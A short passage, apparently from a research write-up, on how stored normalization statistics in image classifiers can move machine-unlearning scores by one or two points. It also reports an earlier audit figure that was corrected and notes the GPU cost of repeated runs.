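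The recomputed numbers also depend on a convention, so they are not more correct than the published ones. An early version of the audit processed the images differently and found a largest family shift of 5.0 points, which fell to 2.5 after a correction. The findings don't extend to most language models, whose normalization layers store no such statistics. But for image classifiers of this kind, a lead of one or two points between two checkpoints may come from the stored statistics rather than from better unlearning. The ten repeats take less than 40 minutes of GPU time per checkpoint.
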